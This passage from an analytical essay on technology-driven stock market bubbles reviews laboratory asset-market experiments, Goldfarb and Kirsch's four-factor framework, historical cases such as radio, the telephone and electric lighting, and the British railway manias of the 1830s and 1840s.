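In one of the short sessions, each investor started with ten shares and 10,000 points of cash, and each share would pay its dividend at the end of period 30. But the instructions warned that the session would probably stop earlier. If it did, investors would receive, instead of the dividend, a price for each share equal to the average forecast of the next period's price by a separate group of "predictors", who were paid according to their accuracy. The investors had signed up for two to three hours, had already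 spent about an hour and a half on instructions and practice, and knew that each period took four or five minutes, so they could easily work out that the session would end before period 30.

When investors will collect the dividend themselves, they can reason backwards from it. If a share is about to pay 175 points, nobody should pay much more than 175 in the last period. Anyone who sees this won't pay much more in the period before, because they couldn't resell at a higher price, and the same reasoning applies back to the first period. In the short sessions, investors have no such payment to reason back from. A share is worth whatever the predictors forecast, the predictors look at recent prices, and recent prices depend on what investors think the predictors will forecast, so almost any price can hold if people expect it to. Hirota and Sunder therefore refused to count the average forecast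 as the fundamental value, because it comes from the market they wanted to judge.

In the long sessions, prices generally settled at the value of the dividend. In the one exception, the price reached 320 even though no dividend could exceed 300. Hirota and Sunder suspect that some traders in that session had misunderstood the rules. One of them sold shares for one point each in the last period because he or she had forgotten that a dividend was about to be paid.

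In the short sessions, prices lost their connection to the dividend, though they did not always rise sharply. In one, the forecasts stayed at around 83 points almost throughout. In another, the researchers paid participants an average of $138 for three hours, because a bubble had made the shares expensive to cash in. To save money, they paid participants in the last four short sessions according to how well they did relative to one another. This weakens the comparison, since people who are paid to beat others may take bigger risks, but it can't explain the $138 session, which came before the change.

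A single late payment produced the fewest bubbles in one experiment but accompanied prices that had departed from value in the other. The experiments differed in who expected to receive the money. Suppose a toll bridge will earn nothing for fifteen years and then start paying. A pension fund that can hold its share for thirty years can value it by estimating the tolls. A fund that must return its clients' money in three years will receive no tolls, so it has to guess what the next buyer will pay, and that buyer may have to guess about the one after. The bridge's business model and revenue lag are the same for both funds, but they value it differently because the tolls begin after the second fund's horizon, meaning the time by which an investor has to sell or plans to.

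Two later experiments test this more directly. In *Investment Horizons and Price Indeterminacy in Financial Markets*, Hirota, Huber and colleagues (2015) created a market in which successive generations of traders passed an asset on to one another. With the asset's lifetime held fixed, prices were further from the asset's value when each generation held it for less time and it passed through more hands. In *Speculation, money supply and price indeterminacy in financial markets* (Hirota, Huber and colleagues, 2022), some investors would collect dividends and others could profit only by reselling. Prices were more volatile and further from the asset's value when all the investors were resellers.

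In the 2015 experiment, however, short horizons raised prices when traders had plenty of cash and lowered them when cash was scarce. Investors who rely on reselling an asset depend on how much money the next buyer has.

Counting the years until revenue arrives is therefore probably the wrong test of the lag claim. A longer lag should matter mainly because more owners will want to sell before the revenue comes, as in the resale models of Harrison and Kreps and their successors. Two technologies with the same ten-year lag could behave quite differently if patient owners hold one and traders who expect to sell within months hold the other.

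### Uncertain payoffs

The traders in all these experiments knew the odds of each payment. A few other experiments make the payoff harder to judge, and the one by Oechssler and colleagues most resembles an industry whose winners nobody can identify yet.

Ten people traded five assets over ten "days". Each asset paid once, at the end, a basic amount between 50 and 90. One of the five also paid a bonus of 80, and another a bonus of 40. Everybody knew that the bonuses existed, but not which assets had them. The average value of an asset was therefore

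70 + (80 + 40)/5 = 94

and this average was the same whichever assets turned out to be the winners. As the previous section argued, doubt about which company will win should not raise the price of a whole industry, and here it mostly did not. The average price of the five assets stayed more than 10 percent above 94 for at least three days running in only 4 of 18 rounds.

The researchers then told traders that there was an even chance that one person in the room had learned where one of the bonuses was. Such a tip could make one asset worth more than the others, but it could not raise the average value of all five. Yet the whole market became overpriced in 10 of 18 rounds, up from 4. When traders could also chat with one another on screen, the number dropped to 3. Oechssler and colleagues had expected chat to spread exciting stories and make bubbles worse, which would also be consistent with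 Goldfarb and Kirsch's account of shared stories. Each version used only six groups of traders, so the exact numbers could easily have been different, but the rise from 4 to 10 is unlikely to be due to chance. It suggests that markets are more prone to bubbles when traders suspect that somebody else knows more than when they all know equally little.

Other kinds of uncertainty have had mixed effects. Oechssler and colleagues describe an experiment by Lucy Ackert and others in which people traded two assets with the same average payoff. Bubbles were more common in the one that offered a small chance of a very large sum. Because the averages were equal, uncertainty can't justify the higher price, as it might for a young internet company whose uncertain growth raises its average payoff.

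Jaworski and Kimbrough (2016), in *Bubbles, Crashes and Endogenous Uncertainty in Linked Asset and Product Markets*, made dividends depend on the profits of a firm that sold goods in a second laboratory market. Sometimes a computer program ran the firm to maximise profit. When a person ran it instead, shareholders also had to guess how well the manager would do. The familiar bubbles appeared in this more realistic setting too.

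But uncertainty can also make an asset too cheap. In *Pricing Indefinitely Lived Assets*, Duffy, Jiang and Xie (2021) studied an asset with no fixed end date. After each dividend, a random draw decided whether the market would continue. On average, people paid only about 40 percent of what the asset was worth, and the price did not rise as they gained experience. Duffy and colleagues found that the low price depended on when traders would learn the outcome, and that neither doubt about the total payout nor doubt about how long trading would last could explain it. This result is less like a mania than like the early telephone shares, which investors left alone until a large uncertainty had gone away.

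### Mistakes and experience

Resale can't be the whole explanation, because bubbles also occur where nobody can resell. Vivian Lei, Charles Noussair and Charles Plott ran the standard experiment with a rule that anyone who bought a share had to keep it. Prices still rose above the value of the dividends. They also gave participants something else to do, in case people had been trading out of boredom, and concluded that boredom was not the cause. The most likely remaining explanation is that some people made mistakes.

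In other markets, Oechssler and colleagues asked traders to forecast both the closing price and the final payment. If the traders had been confused, they should have forecast a payment as high as the price. Their payment forecasts were closer to the true value, so the researchers concluded that most of the overpricing came from people who knew the assets were too expensive and hoped to sell them for even more.

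Experience usually helps with both problems. Smith and colleagues noticed that bubbles became less common as traders gained experience, and Porter and Smith argue that prices reliably match value only once the same group has traded together before. In the research that Oechssler and colleagues review, three rounds are usually enough, and sometimes only about a third of the traders need to be experienced. At least one later experiment, *Experience Does not Eliminate Bubbles*, had a contrary result.

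Even if experience reduces bubbles in the laboratory, traders there gain it by trading the same asset under the same rules. Someone who had traded railway shares for twenty years had still never followed a radio company from start to finish. When a technology is new, all investors are in roughly the position of laboratory traders in their first round, whether or not its business model is clear.

### How far a laboratory is from a mania

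Oechssler and colleagues paid their participants about 30 euros for three hours. A "late" payment in such an experiment comes the same afternoon, so nobody runs out of money waiting for it and the discount rate hardly matters. Critics object to such simplifications, and Palan replies that economic theory simplifies too, and that experimenters can at least add a missing feature and see whether it matters.

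Some features of real manias are hard to reproduce in the laboratory. The experimenter can give traders a list of possible payoffs with the odds of each, but nobody could have written such a list for radio in 1922. These experiments also fix the number of shares and don't let anyone build anything, so a high price doesn't change what the asset will pay. In a real mania, a company whose shares are expensive can sell more of them and spend the money on track or cable, which may bring its revenue forward or leave the whole industry with too much capacity.

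## Comparisons across many technologies: which ones produced manias

Goldfarb and Kirsch began with a list of important technologies and then checked which had produced a bubble, to avoid studying only famous busts. They took their 58 innovations from economists who study long waves, which are rises and falls in growth that supposedly last for decades. For each innovation, they read histories and old newspapers to find out how people expected to make money from it, who could buy shares and what happened to prices. The list includes disappointments such as the hovercraft and the rotary car engine, so it is less one-sided than Perez's five revolutions.

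No database covered the share prices of all these industries, so Goldfarb and Kirsch built some price indices themselves. Their measure of speculation, which they call "frothiness", adjusts price swings for how much the shares normally move. If a gas company's shares usually move by 5 percent in a year and a radio company's by 40 percent, a rise of 60 percent is remarkable for the gas company but fairly ordinary for the radio company. This makes the test stricter for uncertain technologies, whose shares swing the most. If those technologies still produce more bubbles, their ordinary volatility is unlikely to be the reason.

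They then ranked the technologies on a scale from 0 to 8, where 8 means that a bubble is most likely, by looking at their four factors: uncertainty, pure plays, novice investors and shared stories. (Goldfarb has since given AI an 8.)

Some of these factors have little to do with revenue. After Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic in 1927, 127 companies connected with aircraft or airlines went public. The flight showed that one pilot could fly nonstop from New York to Paris, but it gave investors no information about what passengers would pay for a ticket. Polyester and the laser had no such event and no boom. Goldfarb and Kirsch estimated how easily novices could invest by calculating how many months of an average worker's pay it took to buy an average share on the New York Stock Exchange.

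### Where the business model fits in

Even the uncertainty factor covers much more than business models. Goldfarb and Kirsch divide it into technological, competitive, business-model, value-chain, regulatory and demand uncertainty. (A value chain is the series of companies between raw materials and the final customer.) Electric lighting in the 1880s raised a question of every kind:

| Kind of uncertainty | Question about electric lighting |
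|---|---|
| Technological | Should companies transmit direct or alternating current? |
| Competitive | Would Brush, Edison or Westinghouse win? |
| Business model | Should customers pay per light, per watt or by subscription? |
| Value chain | Would bulb makers or electricity suppliers keep the profit? |
| Regulatory | How long would British suppliers keep their local monopolies? |
| Demand | How many people would give up gas lighting? |

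The popular explanation attributes manias to uncertainty about business models and value chains. But a technology can rate high on uncertainty for other reasons, such as doubt about whether it works at all, and a bubble in it would then not be evidence about whether unknown business models cause manias.

Goldfarb and Kirsch also expect an unknown business model to matter less once it is clear which company will profit. After the US Supreme Court upheld Bell's telephone patents, rival inventors had much less to offer investors, who could bet on the telephone only by betting on Bell's company, even though nobody yet knew exactly how it would make money. So in their theory, an unknown business model is most likely to lead to a mania when many companies might profit and investors can buy shares in all of them.

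### How doubt can raise the price of a whole industry

If all investors agree on the odds, doubt about which company will win can't raise prices across a whole industry. Goldfarb and Kirsch's explanation therefore depends on investors disagreeing. They argue that an unsettled value chain produces many stories about who will profit, that each story attracts different investors, and that together these investors push up prices across the sector.

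Suppose two companies are competing for a market that will be worth $100 million to the winner and nothing to the loser. Half of investors think company A has an 80 percent chance of winning, and the other half think company B does. Each group will pay up to $80 million for the company it favors, so the two companies could together cost $160 million, although everybody agrees that the market is worth only $100 million. Anyone who could easily sell both companies short would make a guaranteed profit, so the high prices last only while short selling is difficult.

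*Bubbles and the Value of Innovation*, by Haddad, Ho and Loualiche, provides some evidence that this happens. It used more than a million patents to compare how share prices reacted to new inventions with how the companies later did. According to the University of Minnesota's Carlson School, the study covered bubbles in 49 industries between 1962 and 2017 and followed sales, profits and productivity for up to five years. During bubbles, a new invention raised its owner's share price by 40 percent more than later results justified. Competitors' share prices hardly moved, even though the invention hurt their profits.

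If investors agreed about the size of the market, one company's gain at its rivals' expense should have lowered the rivals' share prices. Haddad and colleagues attribute the pattern to disagreement about which companies will succeed. Their study is the best evidence so far that not knowing who will profit can make an industry overpriced. But they examined inventions by companies in industries already in a bubble, so they can't show that this uncertainty starts one. They also studied doubt about which company would win, which investors can have even when every company charges customers in the same way.

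### Radio

Radio had all four factors. In the early 1920s nobody knew who would pay for broadcasts. Investors could buy shares in RCA, which depended heavily on radio, and the public could follow radio's progress at home, for example by listening to a 1922 broadcast of the Metropolitan Opera. Many novices were also entering the stock market.

RCA's shares rose to thirteen times their January 1926 price by September 1929 and then lost 97 percent of their value by 1932. Goldfarb and Kirsch add that the price did not return to its 1929 level until the 1960s, even after adjusting for dividends. By then RCA was making most of its money from television.

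The story of radio supports the uncertainty claim less well once the dates are considered. Confusion about who would pay for broadcasting was worst in the early 1920s, but RCA's shares cost only $43 at the start of 1926. Later that year, RCA and its partners launched NBC, a national network that sold advertising. By the peak in 1929, investors could see that advertising could pay for broadcasting. Goldfarb and Kirsch expect bubbles to become less likely as business models become clear, yet RCA's share price rose thirteenfold as the business model became clearer. Perhaps the first real revenue made grander predictions easier to believe.

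The crash also hit companies outside radio. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell 89 percent between 1929 and 1932. An investor who put $100 into the companies in the index at the peak had about $11 left, while one who put it into RCA had less than $3. Radio investors did much worse than others, but the wider crash is enough to explain why they lost most of their money.

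### The telephone

The telephone's business model was at least as unclear as radio's, but few investors wanted shares at first. As the first section described, Bell's company had to sell $100 shares for $50 in 1879, and investors rushed to buy only after it settled with Western Union. The telephone still lacked basic features at the time. The first exchange, which let any subscriber call any other, had opened only in 1878, and telephone numbers came into use in 1879.

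Few members of the public could have joined a mania for National Bell's shares. Only 338 people owned the company's 8,500 shares, and 12 of them owned more than half. The others held about eleven each on average. At face value, eleven shares cost more than three times what an average American worker earned in a year. The company placed its shares privately, and people rarely traded them on the Boston exchange.

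Trading in Bell's shares became easier in 1881, and Goldfarb and Kirsch used Boston newspapers to reconstruct the share price from then on. It doubled from $145 in October 1881 to $296 in March 1883, then fell to $150 by the summer of 1884. While the price was falling, Bell's general manager told shareholders that the business had "passed its experimental stage". Goldfarb and Kirsch suggest that lawsuits over Bell's patents may explain the decline. After the Supreme Court ruled for Bell in 1887, the price recovered to between $200 and $230 and stayed there until late 1889.

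They count this as a smaller boom and bust than radio's. It is also poor evidence for the trigger claim, because the price seems to have moved on news about who had the right to the profits. Nothing in the record suggests that investors sold because revenue was late.

### Insulin

Doctors first treated a patient with insulin in 1922. Before then, children with severe diabetes usually died within a year or two of becoming ill. With insulin, they could live. The story was exciting and the benefit was obvious, but Goldfarb and Kirsch found no speculation in insulin.

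Insulin's business model was clear from the beginning, since patients needed the drug every day for the rest of their lives and would pay for it. The absence of a bubble therefore fits the claim that manias come from uncertainty about how a technology will make money. But investors also had no good way to bet on insulin alone, because Eli Lilly, the main American producer, made many other medicines and did not sell shares to the public until 1952. If Lilly had sold shares in a separate insulin company in 1925, investors might well have bid them up, so we can't tell whether the clear business model or the lack of such shares prevented a bubble.

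### The same lamps in Cleveland and London

Goldfarb and Kirsch's most useful comparison involves one technology in two cities. In April 1879 the inventor Charles Brush lit Cleveland's main square with twelve arc lamps, which newspapers reported were visible for miles. Investors could see that electric lighting worked, but nobody had invented an electricity meter, and nobody knew whether the money would come from selling lamps or selling electricity.

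No bubble formed in Cleveland. The company's funding there came from wealthy local businessmen who knew Brush personally. They mostly kept their shares to earn a return from the business, and hardly anyone traded them. There were about forty attempts in the city to raise money for dubious lighting companies, but Goldfarb and Kirsch found little evidence that they raised much.

In London, a company with the rights to Brush's system set up "little Brushes", local companies that each had the exclusive right to supply one area. In the first five months of 1882, British electrical companies registered with £9 million of authorised capital. In mid-May, the main Brush company's shares lost £600,000 in value in three days.

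Small investors could speculate much more easily in London. The stock exchange there listed small companies and charged lower commissions than New York's. It also settled trades only once a fortnight, so somebody with no money could buy shares and sell them before having to pay. The technology and the doubts about its business model were the same as in Cleveland, so those doubts were evidently not enough to cause a bubble.

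The London bust also came far too early to have been caused by revenue arriving late. The government at first planned to give local companies a seven-year monopoly, which people thought was long enough to earn a return. Companies then lobbied for longer, and in August 1882 they got 21 years. Many of the companies were only a few months old when prices fell in May, so investors can't have expected them to have earned much by then.

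In Maryland Today's interview *Exploring Bubble Trouble*, Goldfarb said he thinks bubbles end when uncertainty is resolved in a way that makes the story impossible to believe. His example was Christmas 1999, when results showed that selling online did not yet make sense for some companies. This differs from the trigger claim, because a shop can get plenty of sales on schedule and still discover that delivering the goods costs more than customers will pay.

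### How well the framework predicts

Goldfarb and Kirsch's framework does not sort every case correctly. They end the chapter that ranks their technologies by discussing some that the framework predicts should have produced bubbles but that did not. They present their results as odds, so a few such cases don't refute the results.

Goldfarb and Kirsch are less consistent about which factors a bubble needs. They call uncertainty necessary for any boom and bust, and they say a bubble can't form without pure plays, but elsewhere they deny claiming that any of their conditions are necessary. The point about pure plays is nearly true by definition, because investors can't bid up shares that nobody can buy. Laboratory bubbles in assets with known payments challenge the point about uncertainty. Goldfarb and Kirsch reply in a note that the traders in those experiments were uncertain about what other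 people would pay. That is reasonable, but traders have this uncertainty in every market, including markets for shares of companies with very clear business models.

After settling on the framework, they applied it to thirty more recent technologies, including the internet, personal computers, liquid crystal displays and laparoscopic surgery (operations done through small cuts using a camera). *New Book Identifies Four-Factor Model for Predicting Next Crash* (2019), a press release from their university's Robert H. Smith School of Business, claims that the four conditions helped to separate speculation from reasonable risk-taking "in every instance".

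This check is useful because they could no longer adjust the framework to fit the answers. But they still had to judge how uncertain each technology had been and how good a story it made. Everybody in 2019 knew that the internet had produced a bubble, and knowing this makes it easy to see uncertainty in the 1990s.

A boom can also create the factors that supposedly caused it. Rising prices attract novices, as Goldfarb and Kirsch acknowledge, and give newspapers something to report. In the 1880s, American journalists wrote about the wonder of electric light, while British journalists also wrote about the chance to invest in it, and this reporting encouraged more speculation. Easy funding may even add to uncertainty about business models. If investors will fund fifty companies with fifty different plans, an industry's business model will look less certain than if only two companies could raise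 money.

A prediction has to come before the outcome, and Goldfarb made some in the 2019 interview with Maryland Today. He thought a bubble was forming in machine learning, particularly in self-driving cars, that Tesla was probably overvalued, and that Bitcoin was a bubble that had already burst. Tesla's shares have since multiplied in price. Bitcoin cost about $4,000 at the time and passed $60,000 two years later. These were brief answers to a journalist, and a high price doesn't prove that an asset is worth it, but anyone who had sold Tesla shares or Bitcoin in response would have missed large gains.

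### Fifty-one innovations in companies with share prices

In *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles*, Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues (2018) studied 51 major innovations from between 1825 and 2000. They used statistical tests to look for bubbles, which they define as a rapid rise in price and a later fall, in the shares of the companies that brought these innovations to market. They found bubbles in 73 percent of cases.

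That is a high share, but their sample contains only innovations from companies with share prices to test. Goldfarb and Kirsch also included technologies that investors had no way to buy into. The choice of innovations also depends on judgement. An earlier version, *Two Centuries of Epochal Innovation and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2014), covered only 16 innovations, which they considered "epochal". People usually decide that an innovation was epochal long after it appeared. Some statistical tests also give false alarms when a new technology is changing the fundamentals, as the first section noted.

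Sorescu and colleagues found that three characteristics went with larger bubbles:

- how radical the innovation was, meaning how much it differed from existing products
- how much it could help other products, in the way that smartphones created a market for apps (economists call this an indirect network effect)
- how visible it was to the public when it went on sale

None of these characteristics measures business-model uncertainty, though two may be related to it. Companies selling a radical product have few examples to copy, and when a product makes other products more valuable, it is harder to tell who will keep the profit. Visibility fits better with Goldfarb and Kirsch's points about stories and novices. INFORMS, the journal's publisher, says in its release *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018) that the same characteristics also make bubbles more likely, but the study's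 own summary links them only to the size of bubbles.

The companies usually sold new shares during the bubble, and the larger the bubble, the more money they raised. The mania therefore also widens the gap between funding and revenue that, in the popular explanation, causes it. A company whose share price has tripled can raise money that it could not have raised before, and it will often spend that money years before any customer pays. If a researcher finds that companies in manias have a lot of funding and little revenue, high share prices may be the reason.

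Investors who bought at the start of a bubble and held until the end still did better than the rest of the market. Suppose a share rises from $10 to $50 and falls back to $20 while the rest of the market gains 20 percent. Investors who bought at $10 have doubled their money, but those who bought at $50 have lost 60 percent. Companies sold new shares during the bubble, so a lot of the money came in after prices had already risen. Sorescu and colleagues conclude that the innovations added value to the companies and the economy, but many of the investors who funded them may still have lost heavily.

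### Building ahead of customers

In the largest comparison, William Gildea studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. He found about 200 build-out booms, in which a technology needed a lot of physical construction. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) reports that three in four ended in a bust, and that share prices in those busts fell by a median of 58 percent within three years of the peak. That median excludes booms that didn't end in a bust, so it is not the loss to expect from a typical boom.

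They say that past busts "built ahead of paying customers", which AI, by their estimate of its revenue, has not done so far. This is close to the lag claim, but they don't say how many of the booms that ended well also built ahead of customers. Three-quarters of the 200 booms ended in busts, which makes 150 and leaves about 50 others. If all 150 busts and only 10 of the other 50 booms built ahead, then 94 percent of the booms that built ahead ended in a bust (150 of 160), compared with none of the remaining 40, which would be strong evidence for the claim. If all 200 built ahead, the bust rate for building ahead would be the same 75 percent as for build-out booms in general, and there would be no other booms to compare it with.

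The result also depends on when and how Gildea decided that a boom had run ahead of its customers. Warren and Gildea give no rule for this in their summary of his full study, *Borrowed Time*. Suppose two companies each sign up 300 customers and lay enough cable for 1,000. One finds 700 more customers within a year, and the other never does. Both took the same risk, but in hindsight only the second seems to have built ahead of its customers. If a researcher classifies booms in hindsight, the classification partly depends on the outcome. A fair test would apply the same rule to every boom, comparing capacity with paying customers at the peak before checking what happened next.

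Warren and Gildea's two examples of busts are British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. In both cases, it was fairly clear how companies would make money. Cyclists paid for bicycles, and households and factories paid for electricity, as they had for decades. But companies could misjudge how much people would buy and how much it would cost to supply them. These cases are closer to the overbuilding models of Zeira, Barbarino and Jovanovic than to the idea that investors didn't know how a technology would make money.

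Warren and Gildea also say that AI, like past busts, involves pure plays and outside money, much of it debt. Debt alone could explain some of the busts, since a company that owes money on a fixed date can fail even if its customers are only slightly late.

### Whether anyone has isolated the business model

| Study | What it compares | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfarb and Kirsch | 58 innovations, then 30 recent ones | 1850–1970 for the first 58 | Bubbles are likelier when four factors are present |
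| Sorescu and colleagues | 51 innovations from companies with share prices | 1825–2000 | 73 percent had a bubble |
| Warren and Gildea | About 200 build-out booms among nearly 800 technologies | Three centuries | Three in four booms ended in a bust |
| Haddad and colleagues | More than a million patents | Bubbles from 1962 to 2017 | Inventors' shares rose too much, and rivals' shares barely moved |

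Sorescu and colleagues' 73 percent is the share of innovations that had bubbles, while Gildea's three in four is the share of booms that ended in busts. If each of Gildea's booms belonged to a different technology, fewer than one technology in five had a build-out boom and then a bust. The risk of a bust is therefore much lower for a new technology than for one already in a boom.

None of these studies isolates the effect of business-model uncertainty. That would require comparing technologies that were similar in their pure plays, novice investors and stories but differed in how clear their business models were. Even if each of Goldfarb and Kirsch's four factors were simply present or absent, there would be sixteen combinations, with fewer than four of the original 58 technologies in each on average. The technologies are also spread unevenly across the combinations because the factors tend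 to occur together. For example, new companies that depend on a single technology are more common when nobody knows whether established companies' skills will be useful.

Broadcasting allows a rough comparison between technologies with uncertain business models and those with settled ones. By the time television reached most homes, radio stations had been selling advertising for more than twenty years, so the business model was largely settled. Goldfarb and Kirsch found a boom and bust in television, but a smaller one than in radio. FM radio, which sent similar programmes to a similar audience with better sound, had no bubble. This is the order we would expect if uncertainty about how a technology will make money produces manias. But FM radio and television also arrived after the crash of 1929 had driven many small investors out of the market, which could have produced the same order. A better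 test would be a technology that already had paying customers when large numbers of novices were starting to invest.

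## Railway case studies: manias in a business that already earned money

British railways in the 1840s come close to being that test. In 1843 they had about 2,000 miles of track open and took £4.5 million from passengers and freight. Established lines paid dividends twice a year, and railway newspapers printed the rates. Investors did not have to guess who a railway's customers would be or what they would pay for. The mania that followed was still one of the largest in history relative to the economy. Most of its investors were new to the share market, and most of them lost money.

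The mania of the 1840s was Britain's second big railway mania. The first, in the 1830s, began when railways had much less of a record, but it turned out better for investors. If unproven business models cause busts, the first should have turned out worse.

### The mania of the 1830s

The Liverpool and Manchester, the first modern passenger railway, opened in 1830. Engineers had developed steam railways to haul coal slowly over short distances, and most enthusiasts were surprised when fast passenger travel turned out to be the main source of revenue. When the speculation of 1835 and 1836 began, the evidence that passengers could support a railway came mostly from this one line of about 30 miles. British investors nevertheless committed more than 8 percent of a year's GDP to new railways, according to *This time is different* (Odlyzko 2010). Promoters promised them dividends of 10 to 15 percent.

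There were good reasons to doubt that shareholders would profit. The economist John Stuart Mill wrote in 1836 that it seemed absurd to expect both the Great Western and the London and Southampton to pay, though either might if the other did not exist. Another economist, John Ramsay McCulloch, doubted that even half the projects would pay a decent dividend for a long time. Both men thought railways would be very useful to society but didn't expect shareholders to benefit much, which is what people now say about most technology manias.

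Share prices peaked in April 1836 and then fell. Hardly any of the new lines had opened, so late revenue can't have triggered the fall. The heaviest spending came in 1838 and 1839, at about 2 percent of GDP a year, although many histories end the story in 1836. Britain was in a depression during the years of heaviest spending, and in 1839 the Bank of England needed an emergency loan from the Bank of France.

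Investors kept putting in money because of how railway companies sold their shares. An investor in a £50 share might put down £2 and then get a "call" from the company for another £3 or £5 every few months, up to the full £50. Anyone who didn't pay could lose the shares or face a lawsuit. In January 1840, a Bristol and Exeter share was worth £15, though its owner had paid £40 on it. Some railway shareholders paid other people to take their shares so they could escape the calls.

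Investors who held on eventually did well. Odlyzko follows one original share in the London and Southampton, later renamed the London and South Western. In June 1835 its owner had paid £10 and could have sold for £5.50. An owner who paid every call and took up every new issue had invested £95.50 by the end of 1843, almost twice the £50 originally planned, and held shares worth £172. A year later, annual dividends came to 9.7 percent of the money invested, while government bonds paid about 3 percent.

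Most lines did less well than this one. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, uses a comparison by the historian M. C. Reed of what six companies forecast in 1836 with what they achieved in 1843:

| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of building | £5.7 million | £11.6 million |
| Yearly revenue | £1.05 million | £0.84 million |
| Yearly profit | £0.59 million | £0.52 million |
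| Profit as a share of cost | 10.3 percent | 4.5 percent |

Revenue was 20 percent below forecast in 1843 and closer to it by 1845, so the forecasts were remarkably accurate for such a new technology. This was partly luck, because passengers made shorter trips than the forecasters had assumed but there were many more of them. The main errors were in the cost estimates. One writer said in 1841 that with honest estimates, investors would have paid for less than a tenth of the railways that Britain had by then.

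Whether this mania counts as a success depends on the end date chosen. Odlyzko uses the mid-1840s, when railway shares were rising in a second mania, and the same companies' dividends later collapsed. Odlyzko acknowledges that the calculation for the London and South Western also leaves out the interest investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. People who had to sell because they couldn't pay their calls often lost heavily. But although revenue lagged by several years and costs were twice as high as planned, the companies finished almost everything they started, and by 1843 nearly all the lines paid a reasonable dividend.

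### The mania of the 1840s

The second mania grew out of the first. In April 1845 the Economist explained the enthusiasm for railways by noting that they were the only schemes of 1835 and 1836 to have avoided disastrous losses. Good harvests and low interest rates also helped. Between 1843 and 1846 the ten largest railways increased their passenger and freight receipts by more than 40 percent with only 25 percent more track.

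A company needed an Act of Parliament to force landowners to sell, so the mileage that Parliament authorised each year is a good measure of ambition. It rose from 91 miles in 1843 to 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, then dropped to 1,354 in 1847 and just 8 in 1850. About half of the authorised mileage never got built. By the Economist's count in October 1845, the companies of this mania had a nominal capital of £692 million, more than a year of British GDP, but had collected only £78 million in deposits. Most of the spending came later, as companies called in the rest. These are Odlyzko's figures for the industry, with investment also given as a share of GDP:

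| Year | Investment (£ million) | Share of GDP | Miles open | Revenue (£ million) | Revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 5.0 | 1.0% | 2,148 | 5.0 | £2,328 |
| 1845 | 13.1 | 2.4% | 2,441 | 6.1 | £2,499 |
| 1846 | 30.0 | 5.2% | 3,036 | 7.5 | £2,470 |
| 1847 | 43.9 | 7.3% | 3,945 | 8.4 | £2,129 |
| 1848 | 33.1 | 5.7% | 5,345 | 9.8 | £1,833 |
| 1849 | 24.8 | 4.2% | 6,032 | 11.4 | £1,890 |
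| 1850 | 13.1 | 2.5% | 6,621 | 12.7 | £1,918 |

Railway revenue rose every year, even during one of the worst crashes in British history, and by 1850 it was double its level at the peak of the market. The length of track grew faster, so revenue per mile fell by 23 percent between 1845 and 1850.

*Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (Campbell 2012) includes a share index for the railways that were already operating when the mania began. The index started at 1,000 in January 1843, peaked at 1,717 on 8 August 1845 and ended 1850 at 734, 57 percent below its peak. Shares in other large companies moved much less, with their index at 1,158 when railway shares peaked and 1,126 at the end of 1850. Charlotte Brontë, who had invested in the York and North Midland, wrote in 1849 that shares first sold at £50 had once reached £120 and had since fallen to £20.

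Railway share prices started to fall almost two years before dividends did. Prices first dropped, by 18 percent, in the autumn of 1845, when railways were earning more than ever. Dividends averaged 4.4 percent of the shares' face value at the start of 1843, rose to 7.3 percent in July 1847 and fell to 2.9 percent by the end of 1850.

This fits the trigger claim poorly. That autumn, investors learned that the potato crop had failed, that the Bank of England was raising interest rates, and that promoters were rushing to submit plans before a deadline on 30 November. By some estimates, promoters had proposed more than a thousand railways. None of this was news of disappointing revenue, though it gave investors reasons to expect less revenue in future. The longer slide, from January 1847, fits the claim better because dividends started falling within months.

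### Could investors have known?

Odlyzko argues that investors could have predicted the disaster with simple arithmetic. In late 1845, they expected the industry to have up to £400 million invested by about 1850 and to return 10 percent a year, which would take £40 million in annual profit. If running costs took a third of revenue, the railways would need £60 million a year from customers, ten times their 1845 revenue.

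There was a way to check whether so much revenue was possible. Railway companies employed "traffic takers", who counted the existing coach passengers along a route and assumed that a railway would double the number. Their forecasts had worked well in the 1830s. Coaches also paid tax according to their routes and seats, so the government knew how much coach travel there was in total. In 1834, stage-coaches in England and Wales carried passengers about 358 million miles. If railways doubled that and charged twopence a mile, the result would be

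358 million × 2 × 2 pence ≈ £6 million

Freight might add another £3 million, for a total of about £9 million. But the revenue of the existing lines plus the traffic takers' forecasts for all the lines that Parliament authorised between 1844 and 1846 came to at least £24 million. Most likely, the totals differed because several companies were counting the same passengers. One branch to Harrogate was supposed to earn £20,000 a year but earned about half that, because the town had three lines by then.

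Odlyzko is right that the check was possible, since the tax figures were in a well-known book, but it would have given the wrong answer. Railways took £14.4 million in 1851, far more than £9 million, because the economy grew and freight did much better than the method allowed. Probably few people believed in the £60 million figure either. Odlyzko infers it by adding up all the planned lines, but an investor in one line could expect it to be built and its rivals to fail in Parliament. If investors in every line thought this way, their expectations could add up to an impossible total even though each was possible on its own. The same thing happens when two groups of investors each give their own company an 80 percent chance of beating the other.

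Campbell thinks investors were short-sighted but otherwise sensible. His evidence is the dividend yield, which is a year's dividends divided by the share price. In August 1845 the average yield was 3.15 percent on established railways and 4.26 percent on other large companies. Investors therefore paid about a third more for each pound of railway dividends, which makes sense only if they expected those dividends to grow.

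To find out whether the growth justified the prices, Campbell compared railways with banks, canals, docks and other companies in each of the 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850, allowing for size and risk. On current dividends alone, railways looked too expensive in 80 of those weeks. When he also allowed for how much each company's dividends grew over the next two years, the number fell to zero. When he used six years of dividend growth instead, it was 41. Investors seem to have forecast dividends well for the next two years but not for the years after that.

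That test covers only two years, which is a short time in the life of a railway. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the first two years of a steady dividend make up only about 9 percent of a share's value. Even if investors forecast those two years correctly, the price was justified only if dividends stayed high afterwards, and they didn't. An investor who planned to sell after two years would have cared less about later dividends, but would have been relying on the next buyer, like the resellers in the laboratory markets.

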